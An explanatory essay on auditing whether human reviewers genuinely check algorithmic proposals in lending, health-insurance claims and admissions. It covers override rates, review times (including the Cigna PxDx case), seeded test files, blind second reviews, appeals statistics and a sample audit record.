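B and C both override 5% of proposals, which is also the model's error rate, but B removes 40 errors and C adds 90. Overrides improve decisions only if enough of them are right, and the override rate doesn't measure that. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends that institutions also read individual cases.

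A quota would remove the limited information that the override rate provides. If the bank required 5%, officer A could override another 96 files at the end of the month, choosing those nearest the cut-off because nobody would question them. His override rate would then look like B's, and the bank would lose its evidence that he wasn't examining anything. The bank would do better to treat a very low rate as a reason to read some of the officer's files.

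The bank also has to count changes to lending decisions separately from edits that leave the decision the same, such as rewording a refusal letter. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording work that people share with AI agents, separates corrections that change a decision from those that only refine it. In its example, a reviewer adds a missing detail to the explanation of an insurance claim but doesn't change the coverage decision.

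### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known figure for review time comes from Cigna, a US health insurer. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported for ProPublica that company doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, ProPublica cited documents showing that doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

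Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", in deciding whether to pay for the care of people it already insured, which is claims handling rather than underwriting. Patients suing the company allege that PxDx picks out treatments that don't match preset criteria and lets doctors deny them in batches of hundreds or thousands.

If doctors handled claims in batches, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim could come from a doctor spending ten minutes on a batch of 500, rather than glancing at each claim for a second. He may have thought carefully about the rule behind the batch, but he can't have read 500 files.

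Cigna called the ProPublica report "misleading and inflammatory" in its motion to dismiss the suit. It argued that the plaintiffs who sued after the report misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

No court has decided who is right. The 1.2 seconds is only an allegation in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge let the case proceed but dismissed the claims for the denied benefits, with permission to amend them. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs couldn't challenge the use of PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer had testified that the system never handled their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary.

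The case is still at an early stage. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

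A very short review time can rule out a real examination, but a long one can't prove that the officer examined the file, because he may have left it open while doing something else. Average times can also mislead. If an officer confirms 90 files in ten seconds each and spends 45 minutes on each of the other ten, his average is over four and a half minutes. The bank should report the median and the share of files he closed faster than anyone could read them, and log which documents he opened.

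The time available seems to affect the quality of a review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Granting may be the easier choice for a hurried examiner, while a hurried loan officer's easier choice is to accept whatever the model proposes.

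Measuring review time can do harm if managers turn it into a speed target. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), former Cigna medical director Debby Day says her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She says the time she spent finding mistakes in the files nurses prepared for her counted against her. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation.

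### Test files with a known mistake

Seeded cases measure the catch rate directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways to obtain them. A bank can construct a case, for instance by taking an old file, removing everything that identifies the applicant, and wrongly listing a debt as unpaid while her bank statements still show the payment. Or it can have experienced officers decide some old cases with as much time as they need, then put those cases in other officers' normal queue. The difference between the two sets of decisions shows what officers miss under an ordinary workload.

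A fair test contains mistakes that an officer could find with the time and records he has on a normal day. The mix should resemble the model's real mistakes and include wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. Some mistakes can be found only by phoning the applicant, as with the translator's parental leave, so somebody has to play the applicant and answer the phone. The bank also needs test files with correct proposals, or an officer who overrides everything would get a perfect score. It must stop the test decisions before they trigger a letter or a payment.

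Suppose officers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points.

If the officers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors in a month, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 60% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 46% to 74%. If they catch only 24 of 50 the next month, the drop may well be due to chance. To narrow the interval to five points either side, the bank needs about 370 seeded errors, which would take more than seven months at 50 a month.

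These numbers are far too small to rank individuals. If four officers share the 50 files, each sees 12 or 13. An officer who catches eight of 12 could have a true catch rate from about 40% to over 90%. The bank should use the results to judge the review process, not to discipline staff.

Officers may learn to recognise the test files, especially if the false debt is always €640 or the invented applicants all live on the same street. Suppose officers catch only 40% of real errors, but recognise half of the test files and get all of those right. The measured catch rate is then 70%. Two warning signs are that officers spend 15 minutes on test files and five on ordinary ones, and that the catch rate falls sharply whenever the bank plants a new type of mistake.

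Officers should still know that some files are tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends seeded faults partly because they give reviewers practice in checking. A seeding programme may therefore improve the review it is measuring, but the bank shouldn't assume the improvement will last after the tests stop.

### Checking the files on which everyone agreed

A bank can avoid artificial cases by having a second officer review a random sample of real cases in which the first officer agreed with the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing agreements to find rubber-stamping. The second officer shouldn't see the model's proposal or the first officer's conclusion, and should have more time than the first officer had.

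In the month with four overrides, the officers agreed with the model in 1,996 cases. Suppose the bank re-examines 200 of these and finds nine wrong decisions. At that rate, 4.5%, the officers missed about 90 errors in all. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 165. But even if they missed only 50, the four overrides caught at most 4 of 54 errors, or about 7%. The bank can work this out without knowing the model's error rate in advance.

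At 15 minutes each, the 200 reviews take 50 hours. If the bank does them before the refusals go out, it also spares some applicants a wrong refusal, which makes the time easier to justify. Life insurers already pay for random checks of the applicants their algorithms clear.

The second officer can also be wrong, or just stricter, so a third person should settle the differences, again without knowing who reached which conclusion. This won't catch errors that all three would make, such as trusting a false entry in the credit record. At least some of the re-examined files therefore need to be checked against an independent source.

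An easier check is to compare officers with each other, provided that the bank assigns files at random. If one officer overrides five of 500 proposals and another overrides 45, the gap is far too large to be chance. But the comparison doesn't show which officer is right, or whether all the officers miss the same errors. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on human approvals in software that runs on language models, similarly doesn't treat its log of changes to the system's proposals as a measure of correctness.

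### What successful appeals can show

The reversal rate among people who appeal can't be applied to those who don't, and US health claims are an extreme example. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

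Patients therefore won appeals against about 10% of all denials. The share of denials that were wrong could range from about 10%, if every denial that patients accepted was right, to about 98%, if all of those were wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range. Even the 10% is uncertain, because a patient may win with a doctor's letter that the first reviewer never saw.

The newsletter also traces a widely shared claim that an algorithm used by the insurer UnitedHealth has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from a lawsuit whose plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals but appealed only about 0.2% of denials. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals.

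Reversals can still help show what went wrong in particular cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends that institutions also track how long appeals take, whether people can actually use the procedure, and whether the same mistakes recur.

### When there is no right answer

A lender can check some mistakes against the facts, such as whether the translator paid the debt. An insurer can ask a doctor whether one high blood pressure reading meant a chronic illness. Admissions officers face a harder problem because, as Lee and colleagues note, they weigh several goals that have no common scale, and no single decision is objectively correct. A university may want strong mathematicians, a full orchestra and more students from rural schools, so two sensible officers could choose different applicants for the last place.

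Seeded cases can test only part of an admissions review. A university can add a misread transcript or attach another applicant's recommendation letter, and check whether the reader notices. But it can't seed an applicant who "should" have got in on overall merit. Blind second readings measure how much readers agree, but readers may agree because they share a prejudice.

Randomly varying the displayed score tests whether the score changes the decision, without requiring anyone to know which decisions were right. In Lee and colleagues' admissions experiment, varying the score made little difference. A bank could randomly choose which of two equally accurate models to display, and look at applicants whom one model would approve and the other would refuse. Suppose officers approve 95% of these applicants when they see the favourable proposal and 5% when they see the unfavourable one. The outcome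 for at least 90% of them then depends on which model the bank happened to display, and it is hard to call that an independent review.

A small difference would be less conclusive, as in the admissions experiment. The test also needs many files. If officers approve about half of these applicants, the bank needs about 770 files in each group to measure the difference to within five percentage points.

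### What the financial-services group and regulators look for

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, September 2026) proposes judging human approval by how people behave. The working draft draws on discussions in the financial-services working group of MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. It concerns AI agents, such as software that assembles a loan application and pauses for approval before each change to the bank's records.

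Hsu and colleagues distinguish substantive approval, in which reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals, from reflexive approval. If the logs show consistently reflexive approval, the bank should classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require a person to approve every step. By the same logic, a lender whose officers confirm everything has automated its lending. EU authorities take a similar view of token reviewers under Article 22.

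Hsu and colleagues would look at approval times and the rates of edits and rejections, read a sample of the reviews, and test whether reviewers notice harmless wrong proposals. An outside assessor would still need the bank's own logs, because no laboratory test can show how its staff behave on an ordinary day. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which log patterns prove careful review, or whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual real cases. They also want protections so that employers don't use the measurements to punish workers.

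Insurance regulators seem to focus on documentation so far. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a practitioner's article in Insurance Thought Leadership, summarises what US examiners may request under the NAIC's model bulletin, including an inventory of models, the insurer's oversight thresholds, and records of testing and auditing. The NAIC is also developing an evaluation tool for examiners, which 12 states were piloting in March 2026. A voluntary playbook from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends keeping statistics on overrides, reported errors and complaints. As the article describes them, none of these specifically includes a catch rate.

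The article also warns against fixed audit percentages. If an insurer reviews 10% of 1,000 weekly decisions and AI raises the volume to 5,000, the same staff can review only 2%.

### A record that an outsider can check

The bank in the example could fit its audit record for the month on one page. The figures for hours, time, the correct test files and appeals are also invented.

| Item | Result | What an outsider checks | Publish? |
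|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by route | 2,000 by officers, 8,000 by the system alone | Route log against the decisions sent to applicants | Yes |
| Overrides that changed the outcome | 4 | Proposal and final outcome in each file | Total only |
| Officers' hours on reviews | 170 | Staff schedules | Yes |
| Review time | Median 4 minutes; 35% under 2 minutes | Time stamps and documents opened | Yes, for the whole team |
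| Seeded cases | 30 of 50 errors caught; 2 of 50 correct proposals spoiled | Test files and answers, sealed in advance | Results only |
| Blind second review of agreements | 9 of 200 decisions were wrong | A sample that the outsider draws | Yes |
| Appeals | 12 filed, 5 successful | Appeal files | Yearly totals |

The route log matters in cases like Cigna's, where three plaintiffs could not show how the company had handled their claims. The outsider should choose which files to inspect, since the bank could pick its best work. The record should also state which figures the bank measured and which a manager vouched for, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for their profiles of AI agents.

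Breakdowns can reveal information about individuals, even when totals for 2,000 people do not. If the bank reports one override for a self-employed woman at a small-town branch, her neighbours may be able to guess who she is. The bank should combine or withhold any group with fewer than, say, ten people, and wait for a full year of data before comparing overrides by sex or age. Only the auditor should see officers' notes, individual review times and applicants' files.

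The bank should publish the results together, because they can contradict each other. Officers caught 60% of the seeded errors but, judging by the second review, missed about 90 real ones. They made only four overrides, so they corrected at most four real errors, which puts their catch rate on real files at about 4% at best. Either the seeded cases were much too easy, or the officers had learned to recognise them. If the bank published only the 60% figure, its review would appear to work.
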